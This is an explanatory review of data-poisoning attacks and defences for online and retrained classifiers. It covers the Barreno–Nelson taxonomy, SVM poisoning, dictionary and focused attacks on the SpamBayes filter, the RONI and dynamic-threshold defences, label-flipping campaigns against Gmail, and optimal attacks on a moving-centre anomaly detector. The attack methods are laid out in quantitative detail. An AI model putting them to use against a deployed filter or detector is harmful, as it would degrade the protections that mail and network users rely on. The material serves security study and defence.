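# Defending online learners against poisoned training data: from Biggio, Nelson and Laskov to later streaming defences

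## What online learning is and how its training data can be poisoned

Online learning is a form of machine learning in which training examples arrive one after another and the algorithm updates its model after each example or small batch. Spam filters and network intrusion detectors use it, or a similar method, because what they have to recognise keeps changing. Anyone who can send e-mail to a filter's users, or traffic across a monitored network, therefore supplies some of the data used to train the next version of the model. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model serves the attacker. Practical work on these attacks, and on defences against them, started in computer security in the mid-2000s. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov wrote several of the best-known papers, some together and some separately.

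Most of the systems discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers describing an object, called its features, and assigns the object a label. For an e-mail, the features could record which words occur in it, and the label could be "spam" or "legitimate". A training example pairs features with a label that is supposed to be correct. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, and training searches for model parameters that make the loss small.

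### Batch learning, periodic retraining and online learning

In batch (or offline) learning, the whole training set is complete before training begins. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, lists the usual criticisms of this approach: it takes a lot of time and memory, and new data often require retraining from scratch. An online learner updates its model as each new example arrives.

Many deployed systems fall between training once and updating after every example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a classifier that alternates between use and training, refitting at intervals on some or all of the old and new data. Security researchers often call this periodic or incremental retraining "online" too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) presents a taxonomy of attacks on online learning algorithms, though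 most of the detectors it discusses are retrained periodically. If a detector refits every Monday, an attacker who sends poison on Tuesday must wait six days for it to take effect. A strictly online learner updates after each example, so an attacker who can observe how it responds can tailor the next example accordingly.

*Online Learning, Stability, and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2011) puts the contrast formally. A batch algorithm A maps a training set Sₙ to a model, fₙ = A(Sₙ), and theorists typically assume that shuffling the set makes no difference. An online algorithm builds each model from the previous one and a single new example zₙ:

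fₙ₊₁ = A(fₙ, zₙ)

Here order does matter in general, so the attacker has one more thing to choose, namely when the poison arrives.

The standard online algorithm is online gradient descent, which neural-network researchers call stochastic gradient descent. Write θₜ for the model's parameters at step t, (xₜ, yₜ) for the features and label of the new example, and ℓ for the loss. The update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

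The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that increases the loss on the new example fastest, so the algorithm steps the other way. The learning rate ηₜ sets the length of the step. *Parallel Online Learning* (Hsu, Karampatziakis and Langford, 2011) gives ηₜ = 1/√t as a common choice. Under that schedule, the rate is 1 at the first example, 0.1 at the hundredth and 0.01 at the ten-thousandth. After a long history of training, new examples therefore have much less effect on the model, whether they are honest or poisoned. A constant rate keeps the model responsive to both.

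### Why a learner cannot just discard unfamiliar data

Training only on data that resemble what the model has already seen would block some attacks, but it would also stop an online learner from adapting to genuine change, which is why the operator chose one. Batch methods usually assume stationarity, meaning that the data a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data, but real data drift. When a firm launches a product, for example, its legitimate mail fills up with words that were not in the spam filter's training data. If the training procedure discards those messages, the filter will keep misclassifying them. Genuine change in the data, or in the relation between inputs and labels, is called concept drift, and it can look just like an attack when only the stream is visible.

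In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues pointed out that an online learner by definition changes its prediction function over time, which gives an adversary the chance to shape the change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to detect. They also described a tradeoff that has affected nearly every defence since. The more prior knowledge the designer builds into a learner, the less an attacker can manipulate it, but the less it can adapt to legitimate data.

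*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, notes that operators of industrial plants often retrain attack detectors on data collected during operation, because a plant's normal signals shift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while this data is being collected, and the retrained detector then misses the real attack.

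Retraining can also make things worse because the current model often helps to select or label the data for the next one. Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker can use this loop to strengthen a weak attack over many rounds. They note that retraining can also work as a defence, because it invalidates some of what an attacker has learned about the detector. They call the secure retraining of models an open issue.

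### Flipped labels, crafted points, added and altered data

A label flip changes an example's label but not its features. A crafted point is an example whose features the attacker has optimised to harm the model that trains on it. For example, suppose a model with a single weight θ predicts θx, with squared loss (y − θx)² and a learning rate of 0.1, so that each update adds 0.2(y − θx)x to the weight. Suppose also that θ starts at 1 in each case. A clean example with x = 1 and y = 1 changes nothing, because the prediction is already right. Flipping its label to −1 lowers the weight to 0.6. An attacker who can also choose the features can send x = 2 with the label −1, which lowers the weight to −0.2 and reverses the sign of the model's predictions.

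What an attacker can change in the training data depends partly on who assigns the labels. If staff label the data by hand, the attacker can change only the features. If users assign the labels, the attacker may be able to fool them. Huang and colleagues thought it hard to trick users into marking spam as legitimate, but more realistic to send them an odd message that they would mark as spam, such as scrambled legitimate text with spam-like additions. The attacker may also control only some of the features. The sender of an e-mail, for example, controls all of its text but not the routing information that mail relays add.

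Attacks also differ in whether the attacker adds data or alters data that would have existed anyway. Huang and colleagues call these the insertion model and the alteration model. A spammer can insert messages with any content but is limited by how many get through to training. Someone attacking a detector that measures traffic volume in fixed time windows cannot insert a new window. Other people's traffic fills the windows too, so the attacker can only alter each measurement by some amount. The natural measure of effort is then the size of the alteration, and a "percentage of poisoned examples" from one setting does not translate into the other.

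### The taxonomy of Barreno, Nelson and colleagues

The vocabulary of the early papers comes from the 2006 article and its 2010 successor, both of which sort attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack changes the training data; an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the finished model already makes. All poisoning is causative. The second axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the classifier (false negatives), while an availability attack makes the system useless to its owner, usually because it blocks harmless items (false positives). Barreno and colleagues illustrate the four combinations with a spam filter:

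| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send innocent messages built from the words of a planned spam, so that the retrained filter lets the spam through | Send spam packed with ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| **Exploratory** | Disguise a spam with misspellings or synonyms until it passes | Forge the victim's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |

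Their example for the first cell is a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" An attacker rearranges its words into an innocuous decoy sentence. A filter that only counts single words can't distinguish the two. The attack works only if the filter retrains on the decoys before the campaign starts.

The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which aim at one message or a handful, to indiscriminate ones, which aim at a broad class. Two values on each axis give eight classes of attack, although specificity in particular is described as a spectrum. The definition of an availability attack changed between versions. In 2006 it was an attack that causes so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes effectively unusable. The 2010 version stresses denial of service through false positives.

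The taxonomy is based on a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know that choice, then decides how to corrupt the training data and how to choose the data used to evaluate the model. The repeated version of the game, in which both sides see what happened in earlier rounds, is the closest to an online learner's situation.

### What the attacker knows and how much the attacker controls

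Huang and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into three parts: the learning algorithm, the features and the data. They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. Keeping the data secret is more plausible but rarely fully possible, since a spammer knows at least the spam. When the learner keeps updating, it also matters whether the attacker knows the model's current state. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence or observes the learner's state and designs the poison accordingly, is much harder to defend against than one who prepares all the poison in advance.

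The amount of control is the poison fraction, the share of the training data or stream that belongs to the attacker. An old theorem gives a sense of scale. As Barreno and colleagues recount, Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that if an attacker has arbitrary control over a fraction β of the examples, and the learner has to reach an error rate of at most ε with high probability, the attacker can in general prevent this once

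β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

The threshold is about 9.1 per cent of the data for a target error of 10 per cent, and just under 1 per cent for a target error of 1 per cent. Very roughly, nobody can guarantee an error rate below the fraction of data that is poisoned. This is a worst case over learning problems, and a particular learner may do better on some data against a given attack. It may also do far worse. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1 per cent of its training messages.

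### Current terms

Today, Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" for what the older papers call causative attacks, and "evasion" for what those papers call exploratory integrity attacks. They keep the availability and integrity categories and add privacy, as Huang and colleagues had already done. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a gray-box attacker has something in between. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the features of the poisoned examples but not their labels. Backdoor poisoning plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers an error when the attacker adds it to an input.

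The old and new schemes classify some attacks differently. In the 2010 scheme, an attack that trains a filter to block one particular legitimate e-mail is a targeted availability attack. In the NIST scheme, targeted poisoning falls under integrity, and availability poisoning typically means degrading the model's performance overall.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine, or SVM, is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. If the classes are two clouds of points on a sheet of paper, many straight lines may separate them, and the SVM chooses the one with the widest empty strip on either side. Only the points at the edge of the strip determine the line, so deleting a point far behind its own edge would not change it. Real classes overlap, so the SVM allows some points to fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line, but adds a penalty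 for them.

In symbols, the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1 and the classifier is the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The strip has width 2/‖w‖, so a wide margin means a small w. Training solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The slack ξᵢ measures how far point i falls short of its edge of the strip. The constant C sets how heavily slack is penalised. A large C makes the SVM fit individual points more closely, while a small C tends to give a wider margin even if some points end up inside it.

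The same problem has a second form, the dual, which gives every training point a weight αᵢ between 0 and C, with Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0. The classifier becomes

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where K, the kernel, measures the similarity of two points. For a straight boundary K is the ordinary dot product, and other kernels give curved boundaries. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), sort the training points by weight:

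- Margin support vectors (0 < αᵢ < C) lie exactly on the edge of the strip, with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1.
- Error support vectors (αᵢ = C) violate the margin, with yᵢ f(xᵢ) < 1. Some are on the right side but inside the strip, others on the wrong side altogether.
- Reserve points (αᵢ = 0) lie beyond the edge on their own side, with yᵢ f(xᵢ) > 1, and have no effect on the boundary.

Suppose an SVM is trained on three points on a line, with a negative label at −1 and positive labels at +1 and +3, and that C, the cap on each point's weight, is 1. The boundary falls at 0, the points at −1 and +1 each get a weight of ½, and the point at +3 gets none. If an attacker flips the label of the point at +3, that point is now far on the wrong side of the old boundary, and the retrained SVM must give it weight. Flipping a label can therefore give influence to a point that had none. Although C limits each point's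 weight, with a straight boundary that weight is multiplied by the point's position, so a distant point can still affect the boundary strongly.

### From Berkeley to Tübingen, 2006 to 2012

Nelson was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he, Barreno and their co-authors presented the first taxonomy in Taipei in March 2006. Their article also analysed a simple anomaly detector whose centre moves as it retrains on newly accepted data. This is online learning in the strict sense if one point arrives per round. The Berkeley group's 2008 SpamBayes paper studied a filter that its users retrain from time to time, and the group's later work studied a network traffic detector refitted every week. Nelson's doctoral thesis, on learning algorithms in adversarial environments, is dated November 2010 in the list kept by the University of Tübingen.

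Laskov came to the subject from intrusion detection. He was born in Moscow, earned his doctorate at the University of Delaware and worked at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin from 2001 until a Heisenberg fellowship, awarded in April 2009, took him to Tübingen, according to the website of the Adlershof science park, which housed the institute. In 2010 he and Marius Kloft published an analysis of online anomaly detection under attack. It added more realistic rules for discarding old data to the Berkeley model of a moving centre. He was also one of the two editors responsible for the 2010 taxonomy article.

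Biggio had just finished his doctorate at the University of Cagliari. According to his professional page, *Battista Biggio*, he was a visiting researcher in Tübingen in 2011, the year Nelson arrived there on a Humboldt fellowship. The bibliography dblp lists three papers by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov from that year. One of them, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), deals with an attacker who flips training labels, while the 2012 paper deals with one who crafts training points.

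Both SVM papers study attacks on batch learners, which train once on a fixed set. The 2012 paper's algorithm does use an "incremental SVM", a technique from 2001 that updates an existing solution when a point is added or moved. But it is the attacker who uses this technique, to recompute the victim's solution quickly after every small shift of the poison point. The results on learners that update themselves come from Nelson's Berkeley papers and Laskov's papers with Kloft, none of which Biggio co-wrote.

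The 2012 paper became the most celebrated of the group and won the International Conference on Machine Learning's Test of Time Award in 2022. Biggio stayed in Cagliari, where he has been a full professor since 2024. Nelson worked on fraud and abuse detection at Google from 2014 to 2021 and then moved to the networking company Cisco, according to his Cisco staff profile, *Blaine Nelson*. Laskov led a threat-analysis team at Huawei in Munich before taking a chair at the University of Liechtenstein in 2018.

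## The SpamBayes filter: dictionary attacks and rejecting harmful messages

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that learns from its users' mail. It had been downloaded more than 700,000 times when Nelson and colleagues attacked it in 2008. The filters BogoFilter and SpamAssassin used much the same learning algorithm, though SpamAssassin combined it with other components. Nelson and colleagues considered an organisation that trains SpamBayes on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, for example every week.

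The attacker can send e-mails that end up in the training set. The attacker writes the body of each message but not its header, and every attack message is labelled "spam" for training. That label is correct, because the messages are unsolicited mail from a stranger, so checking the labels by hand would not stop the attack. The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail. A spammer might want this because a victim who loses confidence in the filter will switch it off and see the spam. A company bidding for a contract might want the filter to block a rival's bid.

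The results also apply to a SpamBayes filter that updates after every message. Nelson (2010) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, that the filter learns the same model whether it trains on all the messages in one batch or one at a time, in any order.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each e-mail into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of web addresses and header elements. It records whether a token occurs in a message and ignores how often. Let S and H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and S(w) and H(w) the numbers of each that contain the token w. The raw spam score of w is

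P(w) = H·S(w) / (H·S(w) + S·H(w))

A token that occurs only in spam scores 1, and one that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0. Scores based on one or two messages would be unreliable, so SpamBayes pulls them towards ½. With the default settings, and with n(w) = S(w) + H(w), the smoothed score is

f(w) = (½ + n(w)·P(w)) / (1 + n(w))

To classify a new message, SpamBayes selects up to 150 of its tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the tokens' scores into a message score between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent statistical tests. By default, it labels the message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

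Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a certain word occurs in 100 of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its raw score is 0, which makes it strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The attacker now sends 101 messages containing the word, about 1 per cent of the new total, and the filter retrains. The raw score becomes

5,000 × 101 / (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 100) ≈ 0.50

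At that value SpamBayes ignores the word. If the word had occurred in only 10 legitimate messages, the same attack would have raised its score to about 0.91 and turned it into evidence of spam. Smoothing hardly changes either result. The scores of rare words change the most because few legitimate messages contain those words and offset the attack, but each rare word is also less likely to appear in the victim's future mail.

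### The dictionary attack

Adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of the other words in it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best, in theory, by including every possible token. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with word lists and called the result a dictionary attack. One list was the 98,568-word English dictionary from the spelling checker Aspell. The other contained the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts to Usenet, an internet discussion system, so it included slang and common misspellings.

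They tested the attack on samples of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public corpus based on the e-mail of the energy company Enron. With 101 attack messages in the training set, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The Aspell list did less damage, but still enough to make the filter useless to most people. A simulated attack that included every token quickly led the filter to label all legitimate mail as spam.

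The 1 per cent is a share of messages, and the attack messages were very long. At 2 per cent, or 204 e-mails, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original data set, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. At 1 per cent the ratios would be about half that, so most of the text in the training set would still come from the attacker.

Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, noticed this within days and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter trains on per message. With a limit of 500, an attacker would need 180 messages to cover the 90,000-word list once. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that a defender might look at message size or word distribution and thought attackers could adjust, but they chose not to investigate this further. A shorter list does work to some extent. In his thesis experiments, Nelson found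 that the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words were also enough to make the filter unusable when the attacker controlled 1 per cent of the training data.

### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular message needs far fewer words. In the contract example, the attacker sends spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its staff. When the filter retrains, the scores of those words rise, and the real bid looks more like spam.

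Nelson and colleagues simulated an attacker who guesses each token of the target message with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages against a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30 per cent of the tokens changed the classification of 60 per cent of the targets. With a 50 per cent chance of guessing each token, 100 attack messages caused the filter to misclassify 32 per cent of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox about 90 per cent of the time.

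The filter labelled many of these targets "unsure" rather than spam. In later tests by the same group, attack messages made up 1 per cent of a 1,000-message inbox. An attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the tokens pushed 65 per cent of the targets into "unsure" and only 5 per cent into spam. When the attacker knew every token, 86 per cent went to spam. The harm from an "unsure" label depends on the mail program, since some programs leave such messages in the inbox and others move them to a folder that the user may seldom open.

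### Moving the thresholds

One of the two defences in the 2008 paper changes the filter's thresholds and leaves the attack messages in the training set. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it tends to raise those of spam as well. If legitimate messages still score lower than spam, new thresholds could separate the two again.

The dynamic threshold defence trains a filter on half of the training set and uses it to score the other half. For any possible threshold t, it counts the spam messages scoring below t and the legitimate messages scoring above t, which are the two kinds of mistake that a cut at t would make. It then computes

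g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + legitimate above t)

As t rises, g rises from 0 to 1. The defence sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95, or uses 0.10 and 0.90 for a narrower "unsure" band.

In Nelson and colleagues' preliminary test against dictionary attacks, the filter no longer labelled any legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount "unsure". However, it also labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled just 1 per cent of the inbox. This is probably because spam already scores close to the maximum of 1 and has little room to rise, so the attack narrows the gap between spam and legitimate scores. If a user's mail program leaves "unsure" messages in the inbox, the spammer achieves much the same result as intended, as if the filter had been switched off.

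### Reject On Negative Impact

The other defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), is a form of sanitisation. It measures what each new message would do to a filter and discards the message if the effect is bad enough. In the 2008 version, the procedure for one candidate message is:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the initial pool of training mail to serve as a small training set, and 50 to serve as a validation set.
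2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Classify the 50 validation messages with both filters and compare the number of errors.
4. Do this for five independent draws and average the change in errors.
5. Discard the candidate if the average damage exceeds a threshold.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. It caught every attack message and flagged none of the ordinary spam. Adding an attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so any threshold between the two figures separated the two groups.

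The effect of a single attack message is visible because the training sets are small. If a filter has trained on 10 spam and 10 legitimate messages, a word that appears in none of them has the neutral score of 0.5. Training on one dictionary message containing that word raises its smoothed score to 0.75, and the same happens to tens of thousands of other words at once. In a filter trained on 10,000 messages, one extra e-mail would have little effect.

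But ordinary mail can also easily disrupt a filter trained on only 20 messages. About half of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so a loss of 4.4 means that training on one ordinary spam message made the filter misclassify roughly a sixth of them. The test included only 120 ordinary messages, so it was far from certain that none of the thousands a real filter receives would cross the threshold.

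The group's larger evaluation, published in 2010, used 100 training and 100 validation messages in each draw and set the rejection threshold automatically. The defence first measured the effect of 50 messages set aside from the initial pool, then rejected any candidate whose effect was more than three standard deviations worse than their median. It still caught every dictionary attack, but it also discarded 2.8 per cent of legitimate messages and 3.1 per cent of ordinary spam. With no attack under way, a filter trained on the remaining messages recognised 95 per cent of legitimate mail, down from 97 per cent. It recognised 87 per cent of spam, up from 80 per cent, apparently because some of the discarded mail had been confusing the filter.

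RONI failed to stop most focused attacks in both evaluations. It can detect damage only to messages that resemble those in its validation set, and the target of a focused attack is an e-mail that has not yet arrived. In the 2010 tests, RONI removed 7 per cent of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's tokens, and 25 per cent when the attacker knew them all. Even then, only 21 per cent of the targets reached the inbox as legitimate mail.

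### What RONI costs and what it assumes

In the 2008 version, each candidate requires ten small training runs and 500 classifications. If all candidates share the same five draws, the filters without the candidate need training only once, which saves about half the work. Training SpamBayes mostly means updating counts, so each run takes little computation, but the unoptimised code in the 2010 experiments still increased training time about a hundredfold. An organisation that retrains weekly could spread that work over several days or machines, but a learner that must update before the next example arrives has much less time.

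RONI also depends on the initial pool being clean. If 1 per cent of the pool is dictionary spam, about 18 per cent of random 20-message draws will contain at least one attack message. If 5 per cent is, about 64 per cent will. A new attack message looks less harmful in such a draw because any already in it have done much of the harm. The first dictionary message raises the score of an unseen word from 0.5 to 0.75, but a second raises it only to 0.83.

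*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that clean data for a trusted pool may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with plenty of it could train on that alone. Concept drift is a problem here too, since a spam filter's pool would go out of date if nobody refreshed it. The Berkeley group warned in 2010 that RONI might slow learning by rejecting a new type of spam, because such messages can look more like some of the pool's legitimate mail than like old spam.

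### Later tests of RONI

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tested RONI against an attacker who anticipates it. Their attack, StingRay, tries to make the model misclassify one chosen target. It starts from examples that already have the label the attacker wants for the target and gives each a few of the target's features. The attacker discards any crafted point that has too strong an effect by itself, so the remaining points look harmless individually but do damage together.

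For this test they adapted RONI to work without a clean pool, by making repeated passes over the training set with a stricter threshold each time. They ran it on a detector of malicious Android apps and on a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities will be exploited. RONI corrected none of the misclassifications that StingRay caused. It also often failed to finish, and the result for the malware detector covers only the 97 successful attacks for which it did finish. They did not run it on an image classifier, because that would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold.

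Suciu and colleagues then built a target-aware version, tRONI, which measures each training example's effect on the target alone. It corrected 15 per cent of the successful attacks on the malware detector, 20 per cent on a predictor of data breaches and 40 per cent on the vulnerability predictor. In that last case, however, the cleaned model performed only about two thirds as well as the unpoisoned one. As *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes, tRONI also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's targets. Someone investigating a known error may know the target, but a mail administrator cannot know in advance which future e-mail an attacker wants to block.

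Suciu and colleagues still considered RONI generally effective against indiscriminate attacks, where the attacker wants as many errors as possible. But *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) reports that RONI did not protect consistently in regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, against poison optimised to increase the model's error. In some cases the defended model did worse than one with no defence. RONI's perfect score against dictionary attacks was therefore due in large part to the crudeness of those attacks, in which every message did obvious damage by itself.

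*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises RONI for needing many training runs and for not specifying how to choose the training subsets. That choice can affect both how much poison a method finds and how many clean points it flags. When Suciu and colleagues designed tRONI, they found by experiment that the subsets had to be small enough for one example to make a visible difference.

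### Attempts to poison deployed mail filters

The idea behind the dictionary attack was a few years old by 2008. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the published evidence, including a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd. They had added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of messages marked as spam that are spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

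Graham-Cumming also attacked a strictly online learner, a filter that classified each message and immediately trained on it, using its own classification as the label. He flooded it with spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, which increased the total amount of spam and so reduced the apparent frequency of every real spam word. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat.

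There was little sign that spammers were using such attacks. Mason wrote in 2008 that he had not seen any spammers use them in the four years since the 2004 report. Nelson reproduces several real e-mails that look suspiciously like dictionary or focused attacks, most of them full of rare words and advertising nothing, but the resemblance does not show that the senders meant to poison a filter.

The evidence for false labels is much stronger. Large web mail services let users report that a message in the spam folder is not spam, and use these votes to correct their filters. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at one large provider and found spammers using bots to control compromised accounts and vote "not spam" on their own messages. Their method detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17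 per cent. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Google's Gmail filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but gave no figures for their effect on the filter.

These attackers flipped labels, which the 2008 experiments had ruled out by assuming that all attack mail is labelled as spam. They also wanted to get spam delivered, whereas the dictionary and focused attacks block legitimate mail. The closest Berkeley experiment is the "pseudospam" attack in Nelson's thesis, in which the attacker sends innocent-looking text under spam-like headers and the victim trains on it as legitimate mail. An attacker who controlled less than 10 per cent of the training data got the victim to see almost 90 per cent of the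 target spam.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. He also advises comparing each newly trained classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a curated "golden" set of normal content and known attacks. The golden set has much the same role as RONI's validation messages, but the test comes after training on all the new data. The test needs only one training run and can reveal damage that many individually harmless examples do together, though it doesn't identify which of them to remove. An attack on a single future e-mail could still pass, because the golden set may contain nothing similar to that e-mail.

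## Anomaly detection with a moving centre: how far an attacker can drag it

The SpamBayes experiments measured how much harm particular attacks did, and a better attack might have done more. Researchers have worked out the best attack, and the least poison it needs, for one much simpler learner, an anomaly detector that trains on normal data and flags anything too far from them. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, trace the problem to the design of virus and intrusion detectors. They credit the first analysis to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph.

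The 2006 result, though encouraging for defenders, applied to a detector that never discards old data. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, examined detectors that do and found them far easier to poison. The full proofs and most of the experiments are in Kloft and Laskov (2012), *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*.

### The detector and the attacker

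The detector treats each item of data as a point in space. It stores a centre c, which is the average of n training points, and a radius r. It accepts a new point x as normal if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r and flags it otherwise. The method has been popular in network intrusion detection, partly because it is fast. Engineers have also used it on wireless sensor networks and on vibration data from jet engines.

The detector moves its centre to account for each point it accepts, and never trains on points it flags. This is a basic form of sanitisation. Its feasible set (the examples the filter lets through) is the sphere, which moves with the centre. The radius stays fixed. Operators usually tune it by hand after looking at the alarms, and Kloft and Laskov note that if the detector learned its radius, attackers could poison that too.

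The attacker wants the detector to accept a point A that currently lies outside the sphere, such as a request that exploits a flaw in a web server. The attacker can add points to the stream but can't change or delete anyone else's. The analysis also assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current position of the centre. Kloft and Laskov consider this realistic, because someone who can listen to the same traffic can calculate roughly the same centre.

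To measure progress, let a be the direction from the original centre c₀ towards A, as a vector of length 1. The relative displacement after i attack points is

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r

The displacement is how far the centre has moved towards A, in radii. If A lies four radii from the original centre, the attacker needs a displacement of three, because the edge of the sphere only has to reach A.

### When the detector remembers everything

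Suppose first that every point comes from the attacker and the detector never discards any. After the i-th attack point, the centre is the average of n + i points, so

cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + (xᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(n + i)

The detector accepts xᵢ only if it lies within r of the current centre, which limits the length of xᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ to r. Only the part of that step in the direction a counts as progress. The best attack point is therefore

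xᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + r·a

which lies on the edge of the sphere, on the line from the centre towards A. The detector would reject anything further out, and a point closer in or off to one side would move the centre less. With this choice, the displacement grows by 1/(n + i) radii. That amount doesn't depend on where the centre is, so taking the largest possible step each time is also the best long-term plan.

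Adding up the steps gives

Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than ln(n + k) − ln(n + k − 1), and these differences add up to ln(n + i) − ln(n). To achieve a displacement D, the attacker therefore needs

i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1)

With n = 1,000, a shift of three radii takes at least 19,086 attack points. A shift of five takes more than 147,000.

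The attack takes even more points if the detector retrains only at intervals, the case Barreno and colleagues analysed. All the points sent between two rounds of retraining must fall inside the same sphere, so no number of them can move the centre by a full radius. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker has four rounds to move the centre three radii. The attacker needs the fewest points by moving it three quarters of a radius each round, which quadruples the training set each time and takes 255,000 points in total. With 52 rounds, such as a year of weekly retraining, about 21,000 points are enough. Periodic retraining is therefore a serious obstacle only to an attacker with little time.

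### When the detector forgets

A detector that never discards data adapts more and more slowly. Suppose normal traffic changes after the detector has averaged 100,000 points, and the detector still accepts the new traffic. Another 100,000 points must arrive before the centre has moved halfway to the new average. The usual remedy is to keep a window of fixed size n and discard one point whenever a new one arrives.

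The simplest rule to analyse is average-out. It discards an imaginary point located at the current centre, so the detector has to store only the centre:

cᵢ = cᵢ₋₁ + (xᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/n

The best attack point is the same as before, but every step now adds 1/n radii. After i attack points,

Dᵢ = i/n

The difference becomes large when the target is far away. These are the minimum numbers of attack points for n = 1,000:

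| Shift needed, in radii | All data remembered | Window with average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 198 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 |

If the detector never discards old points, the 19,086th attack point moves the centre by only about one 20,000th of a radius. With the window, that point would have as much effect as the first. Honest points also keep their effect, which helps the detector follow changes in normal traffic. After the change described above, an average-out detector with n = 1,000 would move halfway to the new average in about 693 points. A larger window slows the attack, but it also slows the response to honest change. With n = 10,000, moving the centre by three radii takes 30,000 attack points, and the detector follows honest change ten times more slowly.

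### Which point to discard

The detector could instead discard a random point, the oldest point or the point nearest to the new one. Discarding at random gives an expected displacement of i/n. Kloft and Laskov prove this in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a technical report that preceded the 2012 article. On average, a randomly chosen point lies at the current centre, so removing it has the same effect as average-out.

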